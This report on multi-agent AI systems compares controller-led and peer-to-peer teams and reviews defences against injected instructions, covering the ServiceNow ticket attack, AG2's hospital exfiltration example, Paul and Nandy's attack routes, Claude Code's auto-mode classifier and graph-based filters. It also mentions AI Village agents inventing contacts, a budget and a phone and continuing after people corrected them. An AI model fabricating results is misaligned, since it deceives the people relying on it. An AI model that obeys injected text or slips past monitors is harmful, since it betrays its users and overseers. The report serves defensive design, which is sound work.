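ServiceNow already had something close to a controller. AppOmni describes one component that delegates tasks "almost like a manager" and another, the Orchestrator, that looks for the most suitable agent. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2026) calls the Orchestrator a central management system. In AppOmni's test, these components helped the attacker by finding an agent that could do what the ticket reader could not.

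A controller with firmer limits could have stopped the attack. The administrator had asked for help with one ticket, so software could have restricted the job to the agent that reads tickets and refused to add one that edits records. Splitting the agents into separate teams achieves nearly the same thing without a new controller. A controller that relied on its own judgement would be less dependable, because the hidden instruction presented the extra work as necessary to the original task. It might have noticed that summarising one ticket does not require copying another, or it might have assigned the copying itself.

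In the Village, a controller would probably have reduced the damage without preventing the invention of the contact list. It could have assigned one agent to look for the list, been told the file was empty, and ended the search that day, while the other three agents kept working on the event. But much would have depended on which model was the controller. o3 led the search for a venue and also made up a budget and a phone during it, and AI Village suspects that one of the Claude models would have done better. If o3 had been the controller, the other agents would have received the 93 contacts as part of an assignment from the agent they were supposed to obey.

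Human authority might have helped more. The agents kept searching for the list after people told them it did not exist, but when the organisers told them to drop the venue search and pick a park, o3 immediately chose one. The organisers had changed the task, while the other people had only disputed a fact that the agents had written in their memories. Some visitors to the chat also tried to distract the agents, so visitors' messages were not always worth following. If the system had let a named person close a task and stopped all agents from reopening it, nobody would have needed to persuade them.

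The simplest remedy would have been a structured handoff. If o3 had been required to pass on the list as a file with a stated number of contacts, ordinary software could have compared 93 with the number of rows, which was zero in Sonnet's file.

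## Google and MIT's comparison of controller-led and peer-to-peer teams

The Village's event and ServiceNow's help desk can't settle whether a controller helps, because nobody ran either one again with the agents connected differently. Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the same tasks under each arrangement. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one set of tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers kept tools and prompts the same within each set of tasks and tried to keep the computing budget equal, so that any difference in results would come from how the agents were connected.

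### How the researchers built the teams

The baseline was a single agent that could take up to ten steps per task. Every team had three workers. In the independent team, software joined the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the controller-led team, a fourth agent assigned the work and combined the reports over up to five rounds, with up to three steps per worker in each round. In the peer-to-peer team, the three agents debated for three rounds, also with three steps each per round, and tried to reach a consensus. The mixed team had a controller and some direct exchanges between workers.

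The peer messaging in this comparison was much more restricted than at ServiceNow or in the AI Village. The agents debated one shared task for a fixed number of rounds, and none could enlist an unfamiliar agent with more powerful tools. The teams were also too small to show the controller's advantage of having fewer links to monitor, because three peers have three links between them, the same number as a controller with three workers.

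### Results on six sets of tasks

The table shows the average share of tasks each arrangement completed. The Terminal-Bench figure for peer-to-peer teams is an average of the study's results for individual models.

| Tasks | Single agent | Controller-led | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
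| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 32.2% |

Relative to the single agent, the controller-led team performed 80.8% better on financial analysis and 50.3% worse on planning. Averaged over the six task sets with equal weight, the single agent completed 45.5% of tasks, the controller-led team 44.0% and the peer-to-peer team 46.1%. A company that knew nothing about its tasks would have little reason to prefer any of the three on accuracy alone.

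Financial analysis suits a team because it divides easily. In one example, one worker read news and regulatory announcements, another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, while a single agent had to do these in turn and covered each thinly. But independent workers, with no controller or messages, also gained 57% on these tasks. Running three workers in parallel was therefore enough to achieve about 70% of the controller-led team's gain, and that team beat the peer-to-peer team by only about two percentage points.

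In PlanCraft, an agent must craft an item from the materials it holds. A single agent took three turns to make a diorite wall, in which it looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A controller assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two assignments were useless because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent workers did worst, with a relative loss of 70%.

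Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives an illustrative calculation of the extra tokens such splitting uses. Suppose a software repair has three steps that take 100 tokens each. One agent doing all three uses 300 tokens. If three agents do one step each, there are two handoffs, and each might take 25 tokens to write and read the message and 20 more for the receiver to infer what it left out. The total is then 390 tokens. Splitting the work is worthwhile only if one of the agents can see or do something the others can't.

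Paying one invoice is closer to PlanCraft than to financial analysis, because the system has to read the invoice, match it to a supplier and pay it in that order. A few hundred invoices a week, however, are easy to divide among agents. On this evidence, the manufacturer would gain speed by giving whole invoices to parallel workers and lose accuracy by splitting each invoice among several agents. It may still want to split them to keep permissions separate, despite the loss of accuracy from the handoffs.

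Kim and colleagues also conclude that a team adds less as the model improves, and that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, but the table contains exceptions. The peer-to-peer team beat a single agent that scored 62.9% in office work, and the controller-led team lost to one that scored 34.4% in command-line work. The statistical support is also weaker than the study suggests. When the analysis accounts for similarity between results on the same benchmark, the term for this diminishing return is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105). The analysis still supports the less surprising finding that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well.

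### What coordination costs

The study reports an overhead of 285% for controller-led teams, 263% for peer-to-peer teams, 515% for mixed teams and 58% for independent workers. It describes these figures as counts of messages between agents, but independent workers exchange no messages, and the figures match the increase in reasoning turns over a single agent. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a controller-led team 27.7, a peer-to-peer team 26.1 and a mixed team 44.3.

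Multiplying the number of turns by the reported messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task in each of the three arrangements that allow messages. At this team size, a message filter would have to check about as many messages under a controller as in a debate among peers.

The token budget is less clear. Kim and colleagues say they matched the arrangements at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, which would leave a controller-led team about 170 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent. That would help explain the losses on PlanCraft, where an agent has to keep track of a changing situation. However, they also report that a single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens (on the study's scale) and a controller-led team 21.5, although their overall success rates were almost equal. Both statements can be true only if controller-led teams used about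 three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because the matched budget left out some of the coordination. In Anthropic's own data, a multi-agent system also used more tokens, nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Larger teams probably need disproportionately more turns. A curve fitted to the study's averages predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though these figures are extrapolated from small teams. A company can avoid some of the extra turns by not using every agent for every task.

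### Two meanings of error amplification

The study's most quoted result is that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, while a controller holds this to 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and even doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

The figures measure trace-level error amplification. A trace is a step-by-step log of what the agents did, and the researchers used the tokens in these logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Task-level error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a value above 1 means the team failed more often.

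| Measure | Independent | Controller-led | Peer-to-peer | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Task-level amplification, from overall success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues give the task-level range as roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but the overall success rates they report imply the lower values in the table. By those rates, the peer-to-peer team failed slightly less often than a single agent, even though its trace-level figure was much higher than the controller-led team's.

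The trace-level measure can support the claims that errors cause less wasted work when something checks the workers, and that a controller contains this waste better than a debate does. A company can't use it to estimate how many wrong payments a controller would prevent. In the study's statistical model, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success once the other measures of coordination were included (*p* = 0.658).

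Task-level amplification measures outcomes, but it varies widely between tasks. For the controller-led team, it was about 0.57 on financial analysis and 1.66 on planning. A company should therefore use the figure for tasks like its own rather than the average.

In the study, a controller reduced omissions and contradictions more than peer-to-peer messaging did. Agents working alone left out needed context at a rate of 15.8–25.2%, compared with 8.3% under a controller and 11.2% in the peer-to-peer team. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1% under a controller and 11.5% among peers. Numerical errors, the type closest to the misread comma in the German invoice, fell from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3% in both arrangements. Mixed teams, which had both a controller and direct messages between agents, did worse than a single agent on numbers, at 26.4%. They also had the most coordination failures, such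 as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% under a controller and 3.2% among peers. Adding direct messages to a controller-led team therefore seems to be a poor compromise, at least in the form the researchers built.

### How many errors does a controller catch?

In Banu's simple model, a controller checks the work of *n* workers. Each worker makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the final result is wrong if any error gets through. Without a check, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the controller catches a fraction *d* of the errors, each worker's chance of spoiling the result falls to *p*(1 − *d*), and the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

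If three workers each err 10% of the time, the unchecked team fails 27.1% of the time. A controller that catches half the errors reduces this to 14.3%, still worse than a single agent's 10%. When errors are rare, a team of *n* workers whose controller catches a fraction *d* of their errors fails about *n*(1 − *d*) times as often as a single agent. To match a single agent, the controller therefore has to catch about two thirds of the errors with three workers and four fifths with five. The model somewhat overstates how often teams fail, because it assumes that a worker errs as often on its part as a single agent does on the whole task.

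The trace-level figures, 4.4 and 17.2, don't fit this model. Amplification in the model can never exceed the number of workers, which was three, and both figures are above that. Their ratio would mean that the controller catches 74% of errors, but Banu warns against using the figures to estimate *d* or *n*.

The task-level figures are within the model's limits, but they don't fit it well either. If *p* is the single agent's failure rate of 53.4%, three independent workers should fail 90% of the time, but they actually failed 63% of the time. Lowering *p* to 28% fits the independent workers, and the controller's result then implies that it caught about 20% of errors, compared with 22% for debate among peers. Keeping *p* at 53.4% raises the controller's figure to 58%. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the choice of *p*, it is not much use for deciding whether to rely on a controller.

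The poor fit has several likely causes. A combined answer can still be right when one worker makes an error. Workers running on the same language model may also make the same errors, whereas the mathematical model treats errors as independent. Finally, a controller can add errors, as it did on PlanCraft by splitting a task that should have stayed whole, and the mathematical model has no term for this.

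The fraction *d* is still worth measuring in a company's own system. The manufacturer could put 100 known errors into its workers' reports and count how many the controller stops. The count will depend heavily on what information the controller receives. It can detect contradictions between two reports, but in the invoice example "480,000" and "supplier verified" are consistent. For that error, *d* may be close to zero unless the controller also receives the original order.

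### Teams of stronger and weaker models

Companies often save money by putting an expensive model in charge of cheaper ones, as Anthropic did in its Research feature with Opus 4 over Sonnet 4. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on web research. The seven controller-led mixtures averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. The six peer-to-peer mixtures averaged 2.0 points above those teams, a result the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger model in each mixture.

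In all three model families, a weak controller with strong workers did better than a strong controller with weak workers. The scores were 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's and 23% against 18% for Google's. The differences are small, and each pair is a single comparison on one set of tasks, but they all go against the usual way of saving money, which is to put weak workers under a strong controller. The result makes sense for web research, where the workers do the searching and the controller can only combine the facts they find.

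The Anthropic result is hard to interpret because the study gives two baselines, 32% and 43%, for a controller-led team made up only of the stronger model. The team with a weak controller and strong workers did much better than the first and very slightly worse than the second. Only one of the 13 mixtures combined models from different companies. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers, and its score of 17% was the lowest of all. One result can't show that models from different companies work badly together, and the GPT-5 agents were doing the research, which is a different job from checking a finished answer.

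### Where teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 traces. Their human annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. Misalignment includes cases where one agent misunderstands what another knows or intends. According to *ToMAS* (2026), a later paper that builds a test from these failures, most of them come from poor specification and coordination rather than weaknesses of the underlying model.

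If that is right, buying a better model will fix fewer failures than the company hopes. Cemri and colleagues studied models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, though, and newer ones may well coordinate better. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also points out that the systems in this dataset shared a controller and a workspace. Some of their failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way between the manufacturer's agent and Brandt's, which keep separate contexts. Other failures arise only when the agents have separate owners and private information. The dataset therefore can't show whether a controller causes fewer failures than peer messaging.

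Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through three agents working in a fixed order: a planner, an executor and a critic. Barrak calls the planner's error rate the strongest predictor of failure. On questions from standardised exams, as planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 7% of cases and GPT-4o in 40%.

This finding is weaker evidence about controllers than it sounds, because the tasks were multiple-choice questions and the "plan" was just a first answer, which the other two agents could keep or change. The planner did not split or assign any work. The finding is better read as a warning about what happens after a bad start, and Barrak's figures on that are more encouraging than the headline result. GPT-4o's first answer to the exam questions was wrong 213 times, but only 84 final answers were wrong in the pipelines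 it began, so the later agents reduced the number of errors by about 60%. Gemini was a stronger planner, and the later agents hardly improved on it. Its first answer was wrong 58 times and the final answer 57 times.

Barrak also compared plain handoffs with structured ones that software validated. On programming questions, structured handoffs raised the accuracy of a pipeline of three Claude Sonnet 4 agents from 61% to 98%. A difference in prompts or in how answers were handled seems a likelier cause of most of this gain than agents correcting one another. Claude alone answered 54% of the same questions correctly, but as planner in the structured pipelines it was right 96% of the time, before any other agent had seen the answer. Gemini alone scored 99%, so for these questions a company would have done better to use one good model than the structured pipeline, which Barrak says costs two to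 three times as much as a simple single-model baseline.

This is consistent with the finding that strong workers matter more than a strong controller. In both cases, the strongest model helped most in the role that did most of the work. The first agent in Barrak's pipeline answers the whole question, and the workers in the web research tests gather the facts.

### Older models, small samples and no attackers

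None of the models in the main comparison is current. Anthropic deprecated one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2026, before the researchers could run it on the two benchmarks they added later. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on web research. With each model, both controller-led and peer-to-peer teams beat a single agent. The two kinds of team tied with GPT-5.2, the peer-to-peer team did better with Gemini 3 Pro, and the controller-led team did better with Gemini 3 Flash. These results are roughly consistent with neither having a general advantage.

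The two added benchmarks, for software repair and command-line work, used only 20 tasks each. The result for one model in one arrangement is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so only the averages over many models are worth considering. The researchers used the same prompts for every arrangement without tuning them for each, which makes the comparison fairer but may understate what a carefully designed team can do.

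The study's formula for predicting performance explained only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. When Kim and colleagues announced an earlier version of the study in January 2026, they said the formula could identify the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. In the latest version, this figure refers to held-out configurations from benchmarks that the formula already covered. For the three newer models, the formula wrongly predicted every time that the mixed team would perform best.

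The experiments included no attackers, which is their largest gap for a company worried about hostile instructions. If one agent in a peer debate picked up a hidden instruction, the other two might catch it or might follow it themselves, and the results don't show which is more likely.

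## Filters on messages between agents

A controller that collects every message still needs a way to determine which ones are reliable, and a message filter can help. The filter's value depends on what it checks for, which messages pass through it and what happens to the ones it flags.

### One message through AG2's rules

AG2 is an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems. *Safeguards*, which documents an older version of AG2 now in maintenance mode, describes filters that a company defines in one policy file. Each rule specifies a sender, a receiver, a test and an action.

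AG2's example is a hospital system that texts reminders to patients with diabetes. An analyst agent fetches patient records, an outreach agent writes the texts and a planner coordinates the two agents. The analyst sends the planner a message containing two patients' names, phone numbers and social security numbers. The software has a rule for messages from the analyst to the planner, which masks any text that has "phone:" or "ssn:" followed by digits in a set format. The software masks the matching text in this message and delivers the rest, which still shows that there are two patients but not their numbers. The outreach agent still gets the numbers because it needs them to send the texts.

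If no rule covers a sender and receiver, the message passes without inspection. If a rule applies but its test finds nothing, the message passes unchanged. A rule can also issue a warning, or block the message by replacing all of it with a notice.

The hospital example also includes a blocked message. A tool that drafts the texts returns a friendly reminder followed by an instruction to extract patient data and email it to an outside address. A language model checks this output and recognises the instruction, so the software replaces the whole draft. The outreach agent never reads the instruction, but it also loses the reminder. The planner then ends the run because it was told to stop at any violation. An attacker can therefore prevent the hospital from reminding its patients even when the data theft fails.

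The pattern in AG2's example would miss a phone number without the label "phone:". The printed pattern also has doubled backslashes, so an exact copy would match no phone numbers, although AG2's log shows a match. Companies should test even simple rules on real messages before relying on them.

### What each kind of filter can detect

Besides fixed patterns and model judges, which AG2 offers, a company can use trained classifiers, paraphrasing and structured handoffs.

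| Method | Can stop | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Card numbers, known phrases, forbidden addresses | New wording or formats | Upkeep of the patterns |
| Trained classifier | Text that resembles attacks in its training data | Unfamiliar kinds of attack | Labelled examples, a few milliseconds per message |
| Model judge | Requests that don't fit the task, however worded | Text that persuades the judge | A model call per message |
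| Paraphrasing | Hidden characters, attacks that need exact wording | Instructions in plain language | A model call per message, altered facts |
| Structured handoff | Missing fields, wrong types, instructions that fit no field | False values of the right type | Design work, less flexibility |

A trained classifier is usually much smaller than the agents' models, so running it on every message takes little compute. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested one that added 12 milliseconds per message and flagged 2.3% of harmless messages.

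A model judge costs more to run but can consider context. For example, "Update the bank account" is a normal request from the finance department but suspicious in a report about an invoice. However, the judge is also a language model, so an attacker who writes text that it reads can try to inject instructions into it too.

Paraphrasing uses a model to rewrite each message before delivery. AG2's masking can also use a model to rewrite a message, replacing its sensitive parts. Paraphrasing can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string without recognising the attack. But a faithful paraphrase of "the supplier has a new bank account" still passes that claim to the next agent. Rewriting also adds another chance for a model to misread an amount such as 4.800,00 euros, so it is a poor choice for payments.

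A structured handoff restricts what a message can contain. If the invoice reader can report only a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount, a currency and an account, no field can carry the hidden instruction to change the supplier's record, and the controller never receives it. The attacker's account number still gets through because it is a valid account number. Software has to compare it with the supplier's record, or an authorisation check has to block the change.

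This protection also requires software that rejects unexpected fields. In one attack, Paul and Nandy added a field containing instructions to a tool's output, and the attack succeeded in 38% of attempts. A free-text field such as "comments" can carry instructions too. Most companies will probably want at least one such field, but they can concentrate their more expensive filters on it.

### Where filters have to sit

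Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists five kinds of input that can influence an agent: users' messages, tool results, messages from other agents, retrieved text such as web pages and documents, and the agent's own memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends checking all five, since an attacker needs only one unchecked input. Companies most often miss retrieved text. In the payment system, a filter that checked only requests from the finance staff, who are the people least likely to attack it, would miss an attack hidden in an invoice.

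AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* extends inspection to what agents send out, including replies to users, messages to other agents, entries in memory and audit logs. This is meant to stop personal data and passwords from spreading. An agent that copies a password from a document into its memory could otherwise disclose it weeks later in an unrelated task.

Amazon's own filter, Bedrock Guardrails, can apply one set of rules at each of these points. It can block an item or return a confidence score and leave the customer's software to decide what to do. AWS recommends blocking suspected prompt injection even at low confidence and using scores for less serious matters. It also warns that vague descriptions of forbidden topics cause false alarms, and that frustrated teams then weaken the filter or switch it off. A customer can describe each topic in up to 1,000 characters and add five examples,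 and AWS advises using all of this space. The guidance is sensible, but AWS gives no detection rates to support it.

Paul and Nandy measured the effect of defending only some of a system's inputs. They built a six-agent system to analyse financial documents, with a controller and five workers for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it through 14 routes, which fall into four groups, and made 50 attempts on each route. An attempt succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

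| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filter around each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of communication patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

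The filter around each agent checked a message's format and length and used the trained classifier to look for instructions. It stopped most attacks through tool results but had no effect on attacks through messages between agents, although it inspected those messages too. One plausible reason is that controllers routinely send instructions to other agents, so an instruction in one of these messages is less suspicious than one in a financial filing.

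Signing reduced attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, which is harder to explain. Software attaches to each message a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and the receiver quarantines any unsigned message. This should stop an outsider from inserting a forged message, but not a confused deputy, whose messages would carry a valid signature. The drop may therefore depend on how the researchers delivered their attacks, so a company shouldn't expect the same reduction from signatures alone.

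Signing and filtering together added a small delay of 225 milliseconds to a baseline of 4.8 seconds for a run with 15 messages between agents.

Paul and Nandy presented this study at a workshop of ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each route. They reported an overall success rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after. The table's last row averages 3.2% when each route counts equally, so the precise rate after the defences is uncertain. The researchers also finalised the attack texts before testing the defences, and a filter protects less against attackers who adapt to it.

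### Claude Code's checks on delegated work

Claude Code's auto mode is a permission mode in which a classifier can review messages between agents. It mainly replaces the prompts that ask users to approve commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of those prompts and tended to stop reading them. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

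The classifier checks delegated work at three points. Before a worker starts, the classifier compares the assignment with what the user asked for and can refuse it. This has to happen before the handoff because the controller's assignment takes the place of the user's message inside the worker, so anything the controller asks for would look like the user's own request. While the worker runs, the classifier checks its actions under the same rules as the controller's. When the worker finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, the software attaches a warning to the results but still delivers them so that the controller can use the good parts, though the controller can also ignore the warning.

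The check before the handoff was added later than the March account suggests. According to Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Choose a permission mode*, versions before 2.1.178 did not evaluate the assignment before the worker started. Version 2.1.222 began reviewing other messages between agents. By default, the classifier's rules allow messages between agents that work together in one session, so this review probably blocks few of them.

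Anthropic also limits what the classifier can read. It receives the user's messages and the agents' tool calls, but not the agents' explanations or the results that tools return. An agent therefore can't argue that a deletion is safe, and an attacker can't use a web page to inject instructions into the classifier. Anthropic found that including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. However, without them the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

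Another model scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it detects a possible injection, it adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and return to the user's request.

In the payment system, the check on returned work would probably miss the attack, because the invoice reader only reads a file and writes a report, and the classifier receives neither the file's contents nor the report's text. The scan of tool results might recognise the hidden line. If it doesn't, the best opportunity to detect the attack comes when the controller assigns a records worker to change the bank account, since the user had only asked the system to pay invoices.

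### What Anthropic measured

The classifier has two stages. The first is quick, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to the slower second stage, which reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

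| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on agents that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These rates apply to tool calls, and Anthropic does not report separate rates for handoffs. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

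In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let an agent overwrite the project's history. A company's message filter would have the same difficulty, because "pay Brandt's invoice" does not authorise paying whatever account the invoice names.

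Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers protecting a live system may stop more than 13.6%.

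The figures also indicate that a tired person clicking through prompts would add little protection beyond the classifier. The classifier let through 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, where a person would see fewer requests and have more reason to read them.

Two outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the subset of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

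Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the filter because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about filters. Attacks on it succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI had released a newer version of the review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

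### The price of false alarms

The filter in the introduction's example caught nine of the ten harmful messages among 10,000 but also raised about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms were real. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of handoffs in a task. If each handoff has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter interrupts 4.9% of clean tasks with five handoffs (1 − 0.99⁵). The table applies the same calculations to Claude Code's rates, assuming they hold for messages as well as tool calls.

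| Filter | False alarms in 10,000 messages | Harmful messages caught, of 10 | Share of alarms that are real | Clean five-handoff tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 | 9 | 8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Code, first stage alone | 849 | 9.3 | 1% | 36% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% | 2.0% |

The slower stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets through one more harmful message. That is a good trade if people have to investigate the alarms, unless the extra message causes a large payment to a thief. For critical tasks, a company might therefore send every message the first stage flags straight to a person.

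False alarms from Paul and Nandy's filter would disrupt work much more than its 12-millisecond delay. With a false alarm rate of 2.3% and 15 messages per run, the filter would interrupt about 29% of clean runs if the alarms were independent. They probably aren't, because filters tend to flag the same kinds of message repeatedly. For example, the manufacturer might find that one supplier's invoices always trigger an alarm because the footer asks customers to update their records. The filter would then interrupt fewer runs, but the manufacturer would often pay that supplier late.

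Wording that passes a filter once is likely to pass it again, so five checks with the same filter do not give five independent chances to catch an attack.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after the block. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach, so most false alarms lead to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software prompts the user. If no user is available, the software keeps blocking the action while the agent continues with other work. In March, Anthropic's software ended the run instead.

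The classifier also uses tokens and adds a delay before each action it checks. Anthropic runs it on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses. To reduce the cost, the software doesn't check most file reads or most edits inside the project. A payment system could skip checks on routine status messages and check every message that contains bank account details.

### Filters that use the pattern of messages

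A filter that examines one message at a time can miss an attack that is visible only across the whole exchange. For example, an odd answer from one agent may be a mistake, but if three other agents give the same answer shortly afterwards, that suggests it is spreading.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents agents as points in a network and their messages as the links. After each round of conversation, a graph neural network, which learns from items and their connections, estimates which agents an attacker has influenced. The software then cuts the flagged agents' outgoing links, so their messages no longer reach the others.

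In one test, agents based on GPT-4o-mini answered common-sense questions in a chain while some of them spread misinformation. The share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 29% at the start to 46% after three rounds. With G-Safeguard, it ended at 27.5%. The filter therefore stopped the spread but barely reduced the initial share, which fits the researchers' warning that it can act only after an attack has compromised some agents. It also worked on systems larger than the eight-agent ones it was trained on. With 65 agents, it reduced the final share from 51% to 12%.

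However, G-Safeguard made matters worse for Claude 3.5 Haiku under attacks through tools in all four arrangements of agents tested. When all messages went through a central agent, for example, 25% of agents were compromised with the filter and 17% without it. Cutting links can also stop useful work. If the filter wrongly flagged the controller in the payment system, no worker would receive another assignment.

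*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to repair the system instead of disconnecting parts of it. The software records each agent's state in each round, including the messages, memory and tool results the agent used. A fast model scores the agents' answers for risk. A small language model then starts from the riskiest points and traces the connections to find where the problem came from and where it spread. Another model checks whether each suspicious state is harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. The software corrects the source and reruns the later steps that depended on it.

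PropGuard reduced the share of agents compromised through tools from 41.3% to 9.0% in a team with a central agent, the arrangement closest to a controller-led system. G-Safeguard reduced it to 16.3% in the same test. The system as a whole withstood the attack in 93.3% of tasks with PropGuard and 55.0% without a defence. Repairing harmful parts appears to work better than cutting them out. In a randomly connected team, the system withstood 96.7% of attacks through tools with the full method and 86.7% with a version that cut out harmful parts instead.

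PropGuard takes longer to run than the simpler graph filters because it investigates and then repeats work. The researchers trained its small language model on simulated attacks whose paths they already knew. A company would have to simulate attacks on its own system to train a similar tool, and the simulations might not resemble real attacks. The agents in the tests all used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

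### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

These filters can't be ranked by the share of attacks that succeed against them, because the studies count different things. Paul and Nandy count attempts in which an agent exceeded its scope. Wang and colleagues count agents that behaved wrongly, so one attack on ten agents can produce a rate of 10% or 90%. Anthropic counts dangerous actions that the classifier allowed, whether or not an attack caused them.

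Yang and colleagues found this problem throughout the 197 works they reviewed. Of the 44 that mainly evaluate security, 13 calculated their own attack success rate, using different units and definitions of success, so the same rate may describe different events. A single rate for the whole system also doesn't show whether a filter stopped an attack at the entrance or the attack reached several agents first. They recommend stating whether a rate is per agent, per message or per run, and measuring each stage of an attack separately.

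Tests of the same filter can give different results even when they use the same unit. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard reduced the share of agents compromised through tools from 36.5% to 3.0% in a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents. Yan and colleagues tested it with the same model and arrangement, using attacks from the same collection, and the share fell only from 44.0% to 26.7%. Timing may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues cut links after every round, while Yan and colleagues appear to have applied each defence after three rounds, when the attack had already spread. A company choosing between two filters should test both on its own system with the same attacks.

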